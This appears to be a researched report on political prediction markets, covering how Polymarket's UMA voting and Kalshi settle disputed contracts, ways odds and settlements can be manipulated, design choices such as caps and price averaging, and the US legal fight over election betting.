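Kalshi makes its own rulings by applying the contract's written terms, which often name the source it will use. Polymarket instead relies on UMA, a separate blockchain project whose digital token gives its holders a vote. The process has four steps:

1. After the event or the deadline, a proposer reports the result and puts up a bond, recently $750 in most markets, according to the trading site NexusFi. Since a change to the system in August 2025, only approved users can do this, as The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reported.
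2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the result by putting up a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the result is final.
3. The first challenge cancels the proposal, and somebody makes a new one.
4. If someone challenges that too, UMA's token holders vote, and the more tokens they have committed, the more their votes count. They keep their votes secret until the end, and the process takes two to four days. Those who end up on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

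Few markets reach a vote, since people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals to UMA, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found 558 disputes among 140,582 Polymarket events up to October 2025. About a fifth of the disputes were political, and the disputed markets had drawn $972 million in trading.

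#### Why a voter might not vote for the truth

UMA's voting system rewards voters who side with the majority. The truth is usually the easiest answer for strangers to agree on, so honest voters usually earn the reward. But a voter who expects the largest holders to back a false result does better by voting with them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how blockchain prediction markets work, found that five accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA votes and thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to decide a ruling.

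Voters can also bet on the markets they judge. Suppose it is clear that an event didn't happen and Yes costs 10 cents. Voters who together control the result could buy 100,000 Yes contracts for $10,000, rule that it did happen and collect $100,000. They wouldn't be penalized, because the penalty falls on voters in the minority, who here would be the honest ones. The main deterrent is that a scandal could reduce the value of their tokens.

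In May 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* looked for conflicts of interest among the voters who decide disputed markets. According to The Defiant, it found that the ten largest accounts cast more than half of the votes in most disputed markets. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a bet on the result. Having a Polymarket account is not itself a conflict, and a single interested voter may not change the outcome. But the *Journal* could count only the accounts it managed to link, so the true figures for these links and bets may be higher.

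Wen and colleagues gave five AI models 259 settled disputes and told them to use only information available before the vote. The best three agreed with UMA's ruling 88% to 90% of the time. This suggests that an outsider would reach most of the same rulings from the rules and the news, although a model that searches the web may come across the ruling itself. The disagreements include the models' mistakes as well as UMA's.

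### Four political disputes

In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to Trump's minerals deal before April, which had drawn about $7 million. UMA's voters ruled Yes, although Ukraine and the United States had not signed a deal. Traders accused one large token holder of casting about a quarter of the votes from several accounts. *SoK* cites the case as an example of how voters may fear opposing large holders. Polymarket issued no refunds. According to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket's Response*, a 2025 page from a community handbook, neither Polymarket nor UMA had ever refunded a disputed ruling.

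A larger dispute concerned Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes. Bettors traded more than $200 million on whether the Ukrainian president would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some traders called a suit and others did not. Traders proposed and disputed both answers, and the vote was No. Many Yes bettors blamed the concentration of votes, but UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the result. The wording was as much at fault as the voters, because everyone could see what Zelensky wore but nobody had defined a suit precisely enough.

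The war-map incident of November 2025 involved a different weakness, the source that a ruling relies on. Even honest voters can rule wrongly if that source is false. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine. On November 14 the map showed Russian troops in the centre of Myrnohrad, although there was no evidence of such an advance. Polymarket had a bet on whether Russia would capture the town by November 15. After the bet closed, the advance disappeared from the map. The timing raised suspicions that a bettor was responsible, but it doesn't prove this.

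Bettors can also pressure the people who report the facts. In March 2026, users with large bets on an Iranian missile strike allegedly threatened Emanuel Fabian, a journalist at *The Times of Israel*, to make him change a report. He refused and went to the police, and Polymarket banned those involved.

Kalshi's biggest dispute shows that a central referee doesn't prevent arguments. Its contracts on when Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader excluded death, because American rules don't allow bets on it. When an airstrike killed him on February 28, 2026, Kalshi refused to pay $54 million to people who thought they had won, according to Jacobs, McKay and Salley (2026). Polymarket paid its bettors. Kalshi reportedly gave $2.2 million in refunds, but this report's only source for that figure is a minor trade site, Prediction Markets World's *Study Finds $143M in Polymarket Insider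 Trading* (2026).

Kalshi seems to have followed its written terms, so the ruling was not corrupt. But many customers had clearly understood the contract differently. Anyone who bought Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket, thinking that one of them had to pay, would not have received the full payout on either.

### When the price is a forecast of the ruling

A contract pays according to the ruling, so its price depends on more than the chance of the event. If the event has a chance *q*, the judges would rule Yes with probability *a* if it happened and with probability *b* if it didn't, a fair price is

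*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

For a Senate race with a clear winner, *a* is almost 1 and *b* almost 0, so the price is close to *q*. For a vaguely worded contract on a peace deal, *q* might be 20%, *a* 95% and *b* 10%. The price would then be 27 cents, 7 points above the chance of a deal.

The difference is greatest once everyone knows what happened. After the NATO summit, the price of the suit contract reflected traders' guesses about how UMA's voters would interpret Zelensky's jacket. A newspaper that reported the price as the chance of him wearing a suit would have misunderstood it.

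Exclusions can distort the price in the opposite direction. Suppose a leader has a 30% chance of leaving office by a certain date, including a 20% chance of dying in office. A contract that excludes death should cost about 10 cents, but a headline reading "10% chance he's out" would understate his chance of leaving by two-thirds.

Price and ruling can also influence each other. Polymarket Guide's *Developing an Oracle Philosophy* (2025) reports that UMA's voters relied on precedent and the spirit of the question, and treated the market price as evidence of how a dispute should be resolved. If so, a rich trader could improve the odds of a favourable ruling by buying contracts during the dispute. Traders who push a price too high ordinarily lose money when the truth comes out, but they may recover it if the price helps to decide the ruling.

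Polymarket began issuing more clarifications after the minerals and suit disputes. A clarification can settle an argument before it reaches a vote, but *SoK* warns that one added after trading starts may change what people have already bet on, and that traders who miss it are at a disadvantage.

Most contracts on who will win an American election avoid these problems, because officials count the votes and certify a winner. The risk is higher when a contract depends on the meaning of a word such as "agree", "capture" or "invade". In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that Polymarket was not paying out on bets that the United States would invade Venezuela, even though American troops had entered the country and seized its president days earlier.

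## Which design choices make a market price more trustworthy?

Averaging a price over time protects it with the fewest drawbacks. When Polymarket changed its five-minute Bitcoin contracts in August 2026 to pay out based on a one-minute average instead of a single reading, the signs of tampering largely disappeared. Averaging also makes displayed odds harder to distort with one trade. Betting caps, identity checks and public trading records either hamper honest traders or leave some abuses hidden. High trading volume is a poor sign of a trustworthy price under any of these rules.

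### Do betting caps help or hurt?

A cap on how much each trader can bet makes it hard for one person to dominate a market. Théo, the French trader, spent about $22 million on Donald Trump's main contract in 2024. He would have needed about 26,000 accounts to do that under PredictIt's $850 cap. A biased bettor's effect on the price depends on their share of the money, so a cap limits that effect by keeping each share small.

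The same cap limits traders who would correct a wrong price. Suppose enthusiastic small bettors push a candidate with a 50% chance up to 55 cents. A trader who knows the real chance can buy No at 45 cents, but $850 buys only 1,889 contracts, for an expected profit of about $94 before fees. That won't pay for a private poll, and PredictIt's fees would erase even that profit, because a No contract bought for 45 cents would return slightly less than 45 cents on average after fees. After Trump lost the 2020 election, some PredictIt users kept betting that he would stay in office, and traders who had reached their limit could not bet any more against them.

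Smart and colleagues point out that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges with strict caps on positions. PredictIt's limit was still $3,500 in 2025, while newer platforms let some traders hold positions worth millions. The good record of the small exchanges therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the large ones.

Clinton and Huang's results seem to favour caps, since PredictIt made the highest share of correct calls in *Prediction Markets?*. Easier questions explain only part of that lead. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), markets on niche questions, such as a candidate's exact winning margin, were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of question, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly, but PredictIt was still ahead. The adjustment is rough, since a safe seat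 and a toss-up both count as questions about who will win. *Price as Focal Point* describes the result as consistent with a benefit from caps, but warns that the platforms differ in many other ways.

Crane and Strumpf reach the opposite conclusion because PredictIt scored worse on the 2024 presidential race than the exchanges and bookmakers without such a cap. They blame the cap for keeping out money from profit-seeking traders, and cite a 2026 paper by the economist Eric Zitzewitz on how the cap affects prices.

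But that ranking depends on Trump's victory. PredictIt put his chance at 53% on average, against 57% to 60% on the uncapped markets, so it would have ranked above them if Kamala Harris had won. PredictIt's lower price might mean that the cap kept out money from well-informed traders, or that it kept out people like Théo.

An exchange could settle the question by listing the same contracts twice, with the same fees but different caps. Judging the results by accuracy scores would be slow. If the two versions' prices differed by five points and one was exactly right, ruling out luck would take about 1,600 independent races. Repeating the Manifold experiment on both versions would be faster. If caps mainly hold back the people who correct prices, prices should recover more slowly after being pushed under the tighter cap.

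An exchange could also cap a trader's share of the contracts instead of the dollars staked. A 10% limit on each side would have stopped Théo, who held about 25% of the contracts on a Trump victory, without restricting an ordinary professional trader. But no cap works if one person can open several accounts, as Théo did.

### Checking names or publishing trades

Kalshi verifies its users' identities but keeps their account records private, while Polymarket's main exchange does the reverse.

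| Abuse | Kalshi | Polymarket's main exchange |
|---|---|---|
| One person trading through several accounts | The company can match the names, but outsiders can't check | Outsiders can find wallets with linked deposits, but can rarely prove who owns them |
| Betting on inside knowledge | The company can compare users with lists of campaign staff, but will miss their friends | Outsiders can spot well-timed bets, but seldom the person behind them |
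| Wash trading | The company can see it, and the public has to trust that it looks | Anyone can search for wallets that trade in circles |
| A wall of standing orders that props up a price | The company knows who placed it | Outsiders see its size but not its owner |

Most of the independent evidence about abuse comes from public records. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* reports the profits of all 243,155 wallets that traded Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which researchers could calculate without the company's permission. But Crane and Strumpf could study Kalshi's traders only because the company gave them records, and Kalshi is the only source for the nine-second recovery in Los Angeles.

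But one person can own several wallets, and the Bitcoin study counts each wallet as one trader because the researchers could not see who owned more than one. The public ledger also lacks unfilled orders, since Polymarket matches bids and offers on its own servers and writes only completed trades to the blockchain. Somebody could hold up a candidate's price with large bids and withdraw them before anyone sold, and the ledger would have no trace of it. Polymarket broadcasts changes in its order book, but without identifying the wallets behind them.

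The order-book feed is also easy to misread. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, used it to guess whether the buyer or the seller had started each trade. The guesses matched the blockchain record only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, tested a common shortcut that treats a trade as a purchase if the price has just risen. It was right in 49.8% of 202 million trades, although an earlier test on busy markets found about 69%. Tsang and Yang relied on similar guesses to estimate how far big purchases moved Trump's price in 2024, so those estimates are even less certain than they looked.

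Openness can also lead honest traders to hide their trades. Théo split his buying between accounts for this reason, which made him look like a manipulator to outsiders.

An exchange could combine the two approaches by checking traders' names and publishing each person's trades under a permanent code number. Rothschild and Sethi had records of roughly this kind from Intrade, which let them pick out Trader B, the account that propped up Mitt Romney's odds in 2012. Publishing the trades a day or so late would make big traders harder to copy. But people might still work out who the largest traders are, and some professionals would leave rather than reveal their methods.

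### Why a busy market may not be what it seems

Exchanges and newspapers often cite trading volume to show that odds deserve attention, but wash trading can inflate it. Someone with two wallets can sell 1,000 contracts from one to the other at 50 cents each, which adds $500 to the day's volume without adding any new money or opinion. This cost almost nothing on most Polymarket markets, which had no trading fees until 2026. Some users also hoped that heavy trading would earn them a share of a future Polymarket cryptocurrency token.

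Estimates of wash trading vary widely. In October 2024, *Fortune* reported that the analytics firm Chaos Labs had attributed about a third of the volume in Polymarket's presidential market to wash trading. A year later, researchers at Columbia University, including Rajiv Sethi, looked for groups of wallets that traded mainly with one another. They estimated that wash trading made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years, peaking at nearly 60% in December 2024. Dubach's estimate is far lower, with a median share of about 1% and a maximum of 22% across 600 markets between late February and late March 2026.

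Much of the difference comes from the methods. Dubach counted only trades in which a wallet traded with itself, or in which the same two wallets swapped roles within about four minutes. That test would miss a ring of three wallets. He calls the result a lower bound, although two busy trading programs could swap roles in legitimate trading. The sample is also a poor guide to elections, because 82% of the markets were on cryptocurrency or sport and fewer than ten were on politics.

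Traders' actual behaviour may have changed as well. Polymarket introduced fees on cryptocurrency markets in January 2026, on some sports in February and on politics in March, so trading with oneself now costs money. Qin and Yang found that suspicious trading fell by only about 0.04 percentage points after the fees arrived, because their method had found hardly any to begin with. They looked for trades that passed contracts around a closed loop of wallets, and warn that nobody has checked the method against known cases.

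One drawback of fees is that they can widen the gap between buying and selling prices. Qin and Yang estimate that the gap grew by about 0.8 cents when fees began, as casual traders left and market makers protected themselves against the better-informed traders who stayed. That estimate is probably too high, since the typical gap across the whole site rose by only about 0.1 cents from 2025 to 2026.

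#### Counting the same trade twice

Even without wash trading, a careless total of Polymarket's trading volume can be double the true figure. When a buyer accepts standing offers, the blockchain records the whole purchase once and also records each offer it used up. If Alice buys 100 contracts from Ben for $62, the blockchain contains two records of $62, which add up to $124. Qin and Yang found that all the records from November 2022 to April 2026 came to $60.9 billion, and that $28.6 billion was left after they removed the repeats.

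Trading volume is a weak guide to accuracy, even when it is counted correctly. Clinton and Huang found that busier markets were no more accurate after accounting for the type of question, according to Good Authority. Kalshi's barely traded House contracts did do badly in 2024, but that sample covered only six days. New money entering a market is a better guide than volume, because traders can't add to it by selling to themselves. Open interest is also harder to fake. Someone can still inflate it by buying equal numbers of Yes and No contracts, but has to lock up about $1 per pair until the result.

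### Settling on a single moment

If a contract settles on a single reading at a known time, a trader can win by briefly distorting that reading. The best evidence comes from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. Suppose Bitcoin is just below its starting price with ten seconds to go. Someone who holds contracts on a rise can buy enough Bitcoin to push the price back up to its starting level, collect the payout, and then sell the Bitcoin at a small loss.

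*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* covers 16,073 of these contracts, from their launch on February 12, 2026, to April 8. The researchers compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, with the months before the contracts existed. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each window was about 50% higher than before. The increase was nearly four times as large in contracts still close to even odds, where a push could change the result. In those contracts, about a quarter of the last-second price move reversed within ten seconds. If traders had been reacting to news, the price would not have reversed.

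The researchers then selected the tenth of contracts with the most lopsided final burst of trading. When the burst went against a side that traders had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in the other contracts. In the selected contracts, 821 wallets made $8.2 million, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

The $8.2 million is the least reliable of these figures, because the researchers chose the 821 wallets for having made at least $2,000 in those contracts, and some of the owners may have been lucky. A burst of honest buying can also overturn a result, but neither luck nor news explains why the bursts appeared when the contract launched and were largest when the result was close.

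A longer window seems to help. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts settled on the same source as its five-minute ones, but trading in their last ten seconds rose by only about 7%, and the price did not bounce back afterwards. With more time, Bitcoin is more likely to have moved well away from its starting price, so a small push matters less often. This can't be the whole explanation, because a price typically drifts only about 1.7 times as far over three times as long, which would make close finishes about 40% rarer. The fifteen-minute figures also come from earlier months, when fewer people may have thought of pushing the price just before the close.

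The other change is to settle on an average price, which Polymarket began doing for these contracts in August 2026, weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study. It soon lengthened the averaging period to the last 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. In the 79 days before the change, sides that traders had put at 90% or more lost 27% of the time when a large final burst went against them. In an equal period afterwards, they lost 2.5% of the time, about the same as in ordinary contracts. Profits for the wallets that had made the most fell from $7.4 million to $8,000, but this is weaker evidence than the lower loss rate, because wallets that had only been lucky would also have stopped winning.

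Using several price sources protects a contract only if the sources don't copy one another. The settlement price already drew on many exchanges, but traders who profit from price differences keep prices on those exchanges nearly equal within seconds, so a price push on the largest one spread to the others.

#### Prices, polls and maps

Some political contracts depend on a reading as fragile as that of a contract that closes every five minutes, though few close that often. The side bet of September 6, 2024, failed because traders had to keep Harris ahead on Polymarket for most of a three-hour window. If it had settled on the price at exactly 3pm, they would have needed to hold her lead only for a moment.

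Other contracts settle on a polling average, such as a president's approval rating on a certain date. Suppose the average is 41.5%, based on ten equally weighted polls, and a contract pays if it is above 42%. One new poll ten points above the average would raise it to 42.4%, and the contract would pay. That poll could be an honest outlier or the work of someone like the 21-year-old who invented a polling firm in August 2026. An exchange can protect such a contract by naming the accepted pollsters in advance and using the average over a week or more. It could also use the median poll, which a single extreme result barely moves. A fixed list of pollsters would, however, exclude honest newcomers.

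The bet on the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad depended on a single map that was briefly wrong. Requiring the map to show the town as captured for three days in a row would probably have avoided the problem. A second map would help only if its makers did their own research. Each safeguard delays payment, and a second map creates a new dispute whenever the maps differ.

### Which number should the screen show?

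Suppose a contract on an obscure House race has a best bid of 44 cents, for 200 contracts. Traders are offering 100 contracts at 50 cents and 300 more at 58. The only trade of the past day was for 20 contracts, at 45 cents. Somebody then buys 150 contracts for $79, paying 50 cents each for the first 100 and 58 cents each for the rest. Nobody else trades for the next hour.

| Way of calculating the odds | Before the purchase | An hour later |
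|---|---|---|
| Last price | 45% | 58% |
| Midpoint of the best bid and offer | 47% | 51% |
| Average trade price over 24 hours, weighted by contracts | 45% | 52% |
| Average midpoint over 24 hours, weighted by time | 47% | 47% |

On a website that shows the last price, the purchase would turn the candidate from underdog to favourite, although nothing about the race has changed. If the true chance is 47%, the buyer's expected loss is only about $8.50. Polymarket's help pages have described a mixed rule, under which the site shows the midpoint between bid and offer unless the gap is more than 10 cents, in which case it shows the last price. In this example, the purchase widens the gap from 6 cents to 14, so the displayed odds would jump from 47% to 58%. The rule therefore uses the last price, the easiest number to manipulate, just when the market is thinnest.

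A person with two wallets can even move the last price without risk. They could offer ten contracts at 49 cents from one wallet and buy them with the other, raising the last price from 45 to 49. Wash trading can therefore affect the odds as well as the volume. The midpoint is better, but a bid for ten contracts at 49 cents would still lift it from 47 to 49.5. The bidder puts up only $4.90 and can withdraw the bid if nobody accepts it. An exchange could prevent this by ignoring orders below a minimum size when calculating the midpoint.

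A volume-weighted average price works badly in a thin market, because the person pushing the price supplies most of the volume. A time-weighted average is much safer, since the manipulator has to hold the price in place for hours while other traders sell to them. But a long average is slow to reflect real news. If a debate raised the true chance from 47% to 60%, a 24-hour average would still be at about 50% six hours later. An hourly average is a reasonable compromise during a campaign, and it makes sense to show the current midpoint beside it on election night. No average would have stopped Théo or Trader B, who supported their candidates for weeks.

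#### Showing how solid the number is

Sites could also show the gap between the best bid and offer. In Dubach's sample, contracts near even odds typically had a gap of about 2 cents, so the midpoint was within about a cent of a price at which someone could trade. Political contracts often have much wider gaps. For the House race above, showing "44% to 50%" would be more honest than showing 47%. After the purchase, the range would widen to "44% to 58%", a clear sign that few people were trading.

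The greater a market's depth, meaning the number of contracts on offer near the current price, the more money it takes to move the odds. Dubach found that the best bid and offer typically held only about 14% of the contracts available at the ten best prices on each side, so a site that counted only the best bid and offer would understate the depth. The cost of moving the price by five points is easier to understand than depth, and for the House race it would be well under $100. But depth can disappear, as Trader B's wall of orders did.

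The number of holders matters too, but a simple count can mislead. The count is ten whether ten people have equal stakes or one person has 90% of the contracts and nine share the rest. Economists correct for this by squaring each person's share, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The equal group then counts as ten holders and the lopsided one as about 1.2. Dubach applied the formula to the wallets whose standing offers other traders accepted. The typical market had the equivalent of about 32 equal wallets, while the most concentrated had between two and three.

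On Polymarket, one person can use many wallets to make this figure look better than it is. Kalshi could calculate it accurately because it knows who its customers are. Neither company has much commercial reason to put such a warning beside its odds, because a range of 44% to 58% with a note about one large holder is less suited to a headline.

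## What have regulators, states and the platforms done about election betting?

Federal regulators blocked election contracts from 2012 until they lost in court in 2024, and they now defend the exchanges against the states. The judge who ruled against them did not consider whether election betting harms the public. As of early December 2026, the main open question was whether states can enforce their gambling laws against the exchanges, and the Supreme Court had apparently not said whether it would decide that question. The exchanges do most of the policing themselves, and outsiders can check little of it.

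### Financial product, bet or banned contract?

The Commodity Exchange Act gives the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) exclusive authority over futures and swaps on registered exchanges. Swaps can include contracts that pay out depending on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". An election arguably qualifies, since the winner may change taxes or tariffs. The CFTC argues that federal law then overrides state gambling law on those exchanges.

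States argue that staking money on an uncertain event is gambling, which they have long regulated. Half of them have laws against betting on elections. According to Levy, these laws were meant to ensure that people vote for the candidate they think is best, regardless of what they could win from a bet.

The CFTC can ban even a genuine swap under a clause of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act known as the special rule. Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection With the Special Rule* explains that the commission may bar an event contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that is illegal under federal or state law, or something similar. The commission must first show that the contract involves one of these activities, and Kalshi won its case on that question.

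### Kalshi against the CFTC

The CFTC first used this power in 2012, to stop the exchange Nadex from listing contracts on the presidency and control of Congress. It said that betting on elections was gaming, that the contracts were not useful for managing business risk, and that they could damage the integrity of elections. The agency recounts this history in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule that rejects much of the agency's earlier reasoning.

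In June 2023 Kalshi filed to list contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress, and in September the Commodity Futures Trading Commission prohibited them. It reasoned that gaming means gambling, that gambling includes staking money on other people's contests, and that an election is such a contest. It also found that the contracts involved illegal activity, because many states outlaw election bets.

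On the public interest, the commission said that control of Congress had no economic effects direct enough to insure against. It warned that someone could manipulate the market to influence an election or interfere in an election to win a bet, and that the contracts could reward people for spreading misinformation about a candidate's chances. It also said it was poorly equipped to investigate election-related activity.

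Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington overturned the commission's order, finding that the contracts involved neither gaming nor illegal activity. The commission may weigh the public interest only when a contract involves a listed activity, so she didn't have to decide whether the warnings about manipulation were right.

When the agency asked the appeals court to pause the ruling, the court considered the possible harm but refused because the agency had too little concrete evidence of it. This preliminary decision came weeks before the first presidential election in which Kalshi offered contracts. The agency dropped its appeal in May 2025, so the appeals court never ruled on the main dispute.

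### The agency changes sides

In 2024 the CFTC proposed a rule that would have banned election contracts along with other "gaming". Its new chairman, Michael Selig, withdrew the proposal in February 2026. In June the commission proposed a replacement that would take election contracts out of the special rule.

The proposal's argument depends on the word "involve". Buying a contract on a terrorist attack is not terrorism, so in that case the word must refer to the event itself. If it means the same thing for gaming, the question is whether an election is a game, and it doesn't matter whether betting on one is gambling. The proposal defines gaming as a rule-governed activity that people take part in for recreation or entertainment, with outcomes that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability, a definition that covers football but not elections.

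This doesn't fully answer the 2023 order, in which the commission read "involve" to cover both the event and the act of betting on it. A better objection to the old reading is that it would cover every event contract. New Hampshire, for example, defines gambling as risking something of value on a future event outside one's control, so even a contract on rainfall would involve illegal activity.

The proposal lists several reasons to find a contract contrary to the public interest, including the risk of manipulation, leaks of inside information and an unreliable way of settling the result. Under the new reading, the commission would weigh these only for contracts that involve a listed activity, so an ordinary election contract would escape this review however easy it was to manipulate. The agency would still have its general powers against fraud and manipulation, and the law separately forbids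 exchanges from listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* (Shaw, 2026) argues that industry-friendly regulators are misapplying the act and creating red tape for themselves.

Some political contracts would still fall under the special rule. Under the proposal, a contract on whether a leader will be out of office by a certain date involves assassination, because killing the leader could settle it. An exchange can avoid this by specifying which ways of leaving office count, such as resignation or electoral defeat. But terms like these also caused Kalshi's dispute with its customers over Ali Khamenei's death.

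Exchanges can list a contract one business day after certifying that it complies with the law. Under the proposal, the commission would have 90 days to review a doubtful contract and could ask the exchange to suspend trading, but the exchange could refuse. A contract listed in mid-September could therefore settle on Election Day before the review ended.

The commission approved the final rule on December 4, 2026, but its announcement gave no details of the provisions, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) describes the rule as replacing blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test, which matches the June proposal. Gayed adds that a day earlier the commission had proposed strict rules on advertising to retail customers.

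### Enforcement and trading records

The CFTC now allows election contracts but has begun to punish people who cheat on event contracts. In February 2026 it announced that its ban on fraud and manipulation covers event contracts. Its first insider-trading case over such contracts was against Gannon Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president. On July 31 it settled charges against the former congressman George Santos for manipulating a contract whose outcome he controlled, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026). Neither case involved odds on who would win an election.

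The CFTC announced a rule on data reporting on November 23 (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). From January 29, 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). These records could help investigators find someone who trades through several accounts, as the French trader Théo did in 2024. But the rule would not apply to Polymarket's offshore exchange, where Théo traded.

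The agency still relies on the exchanges, which its staff call "front-line regulators", to watch their own markets. The number of exchanges it oversees grows each year. K&L Gates counted 12 new registered exchanges between the start of 2025 and late August 2026, with 14 applications pending.

### The states fight back

Most state cases are about sports betting, which brings in most of the exchanges' money, but their outcome could also decide whether states can stop election betting. Washington State's lawsuit against Kalshi, filed in March 2026, covers both sports and election betting. The CFTC and the Justice Department have taken the exchanges' side and sued several states, including Arizona, Illinois and New York, to stop them from enforcing their gambling laws.

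Courts have disagreed about whether states can restrict prediction markets. In April the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey held that Kalshi would probably succeed in arguing that federal law overrides the state's gambling law for sports contracts. On July 27 a federal judge blocked a Minnesota law banning prediction markets, and the next day another refused to stop Wisconsin from enforcing its gambling law.

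Exchanges can also receive contradictory orders. A Michigan state court ordered Kalshi to cancel some trades with Michigan residents. The CFTC then used its emergency powers to order Kalshi to honour the trades, but Kalshi had reportedly already cancelled them.

New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on September 2 to decide who should regulate Kalshi's sports betting, according to NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026). Tupikova (2026) reported in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* that Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia urged the court to take the case. By then the Ninth Circuit had disagreed with the appeals court in New Jersey's case. Garman writes in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions* that the justices had three petitions before them, and warns that one would resolve only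 half of the dispute.

A victory for the states on sports contracts would not necessarily extend to election contracts. In June a federal judge in Michigan held that Polymarket's sports contracts were not swaps because they lacked an inherent connection with economic consequences. It is harder to argue that a presidential election lacks such a connection. If the Supreme Court adopted this reasoning, election contracts could remain under federal regulation while sports contracts became subject to state gambling laws. If the Court instead ruled that states may apply their gambling laws to any event contract, half of the states could enforce their bans on election betting.

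The CFTC is trying to settle by regulation whether event contracts are swaps. In October it published a rule that excludes licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap, and it proposed adding event contracts to that definition, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*. The proposal covers politics as well as sport and culture, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. Without the exclusion, treating sports bets as swaps would imply that ordinary bookmakers were selling swaps illegally. The new definition may not settle the question, because since 2024 federal courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

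### Congress and election officials

Members of Congress had introduced at least 21 bills on prediction markets by late August 2026, and none had left committee. The STOP Corrupt Bets Act and the Event Contract Enforcement Act would ban election contracts on registered exchanges. Narrower bills would stop campaign officials from trading on inside information, or candidates from betting with campaign funds. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

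In April the Senate unanimously barred senators and their staff from trading on prediction markets, but it has not restricted anyone else. The House had not approved a similar ban by August.

Election officials can act faster because they set the rules for election workers. The Straits Times reported in late October that Maryland's elections chief, Jared DeMarinis, had barred poll workers from betting on elections and asked the state to investigate whether such betting is legal there. In Delaware County, Pennsylvania, the elections director asked the county board to add prediction markets to the oath in which election workers swear not to bet on the election.

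These measures are cheap and sensible, since a poll worker with money on a race would give losing candidates a reason to doubt the count. But they depend on the workers' honesty and don't affect outside bettors.

### How the exchanges police themselves

Kalshi forbids people to bet on events they can influence, and it has published penalties against several candidates. It made a man running for governor of California in 2025 give up $246.36 and pay a $2,000 penalty, and suspended him for five years. In April 2026 it banned three congressional candidates, from Minnesota, Texas and Virginia, for five years and imposed fines ranging from $539 to more than $6,200. In August it fined Laurie Buckhout, a Republican congressional candidate in North Carolina, and suspended her for three years.

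The fines are small compared with a congressional campaign's budget, so the publicity is probably the stronger deterrent. Kalshi caught the Californian because videos on social media appeared to show him making the trades. A candidate who asked a friend to place the bets would be much harder to catch. None of these penalties was for a large trade meant to mislead the public about a race, which is the manipulation critics fear most.

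Polymarket has disclosed less. The table compares the companies' claims with what outsiders can check.

| Company's claim | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Kalshi has punished candidates who bet on their own races | The announced penalties, but not whether Kalshi treated similar cases alike |
| Kalshi had opened more than 200 investigations by February 2026, and over a dozen became active cases | The cases it announces, but not why the others ended |
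| Kalshi has blocked dozens of campaign insiders from betting | Almost nothing, because a blocked trade leaves no public record |
| Polymarket had investigated dozens of midterm bets by late October 2026 and referred at least two cases to the CFTC | Trades on its main exchange, but not which ones it investigated; a referral becomes visible only if the CFTC acts |

A large number of investigations could mean careful surveillance or widespread cheating. Outsiders would need to know how many suspicious trades an exchange examined, how it chose them and what it found to tell which. Exchanges could have an independent auditor check a random sample of cases without naming anyone. Exchanges have a reason to avoid bad publicity, but they also earn fees from the traders they are supposed to police.

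### Should election contracts be legal?

Better Markets, the advocacy group that also criticised the 2024 odds, wants the CFTC to treat every election market as contrary to the public interest. Its chief policy officer, Amanda Fischer, told NPR that such betting is "clearly prohibited under existing law". Judge Cobb's ruling makes that claim too strong, though another court could read the law differently. Fischer also argues that the markets are easy to manipulate and that harm to an election cannot be reversed.

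The second argument depends on whether false odds change what voters, donors or campaigns do. Researchers have shown that small markets are easy to move and that odds affect beliefs about candidates, but nobody has shown that manipulated odds changed an election. Supporters of a ban can reply that by the time there is proof, the damage will have been done. Their case is stronger on public trust, because influencers cited Spencer Pratt's odds as evidence of fraud in Los Angeles, though it is unclear how many people would have believed in fraud without the odds.

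Surveys show that most Americans oppose betting on elections. A person can reasonably think that voters should not bet on the result even if betting never changes a vote.

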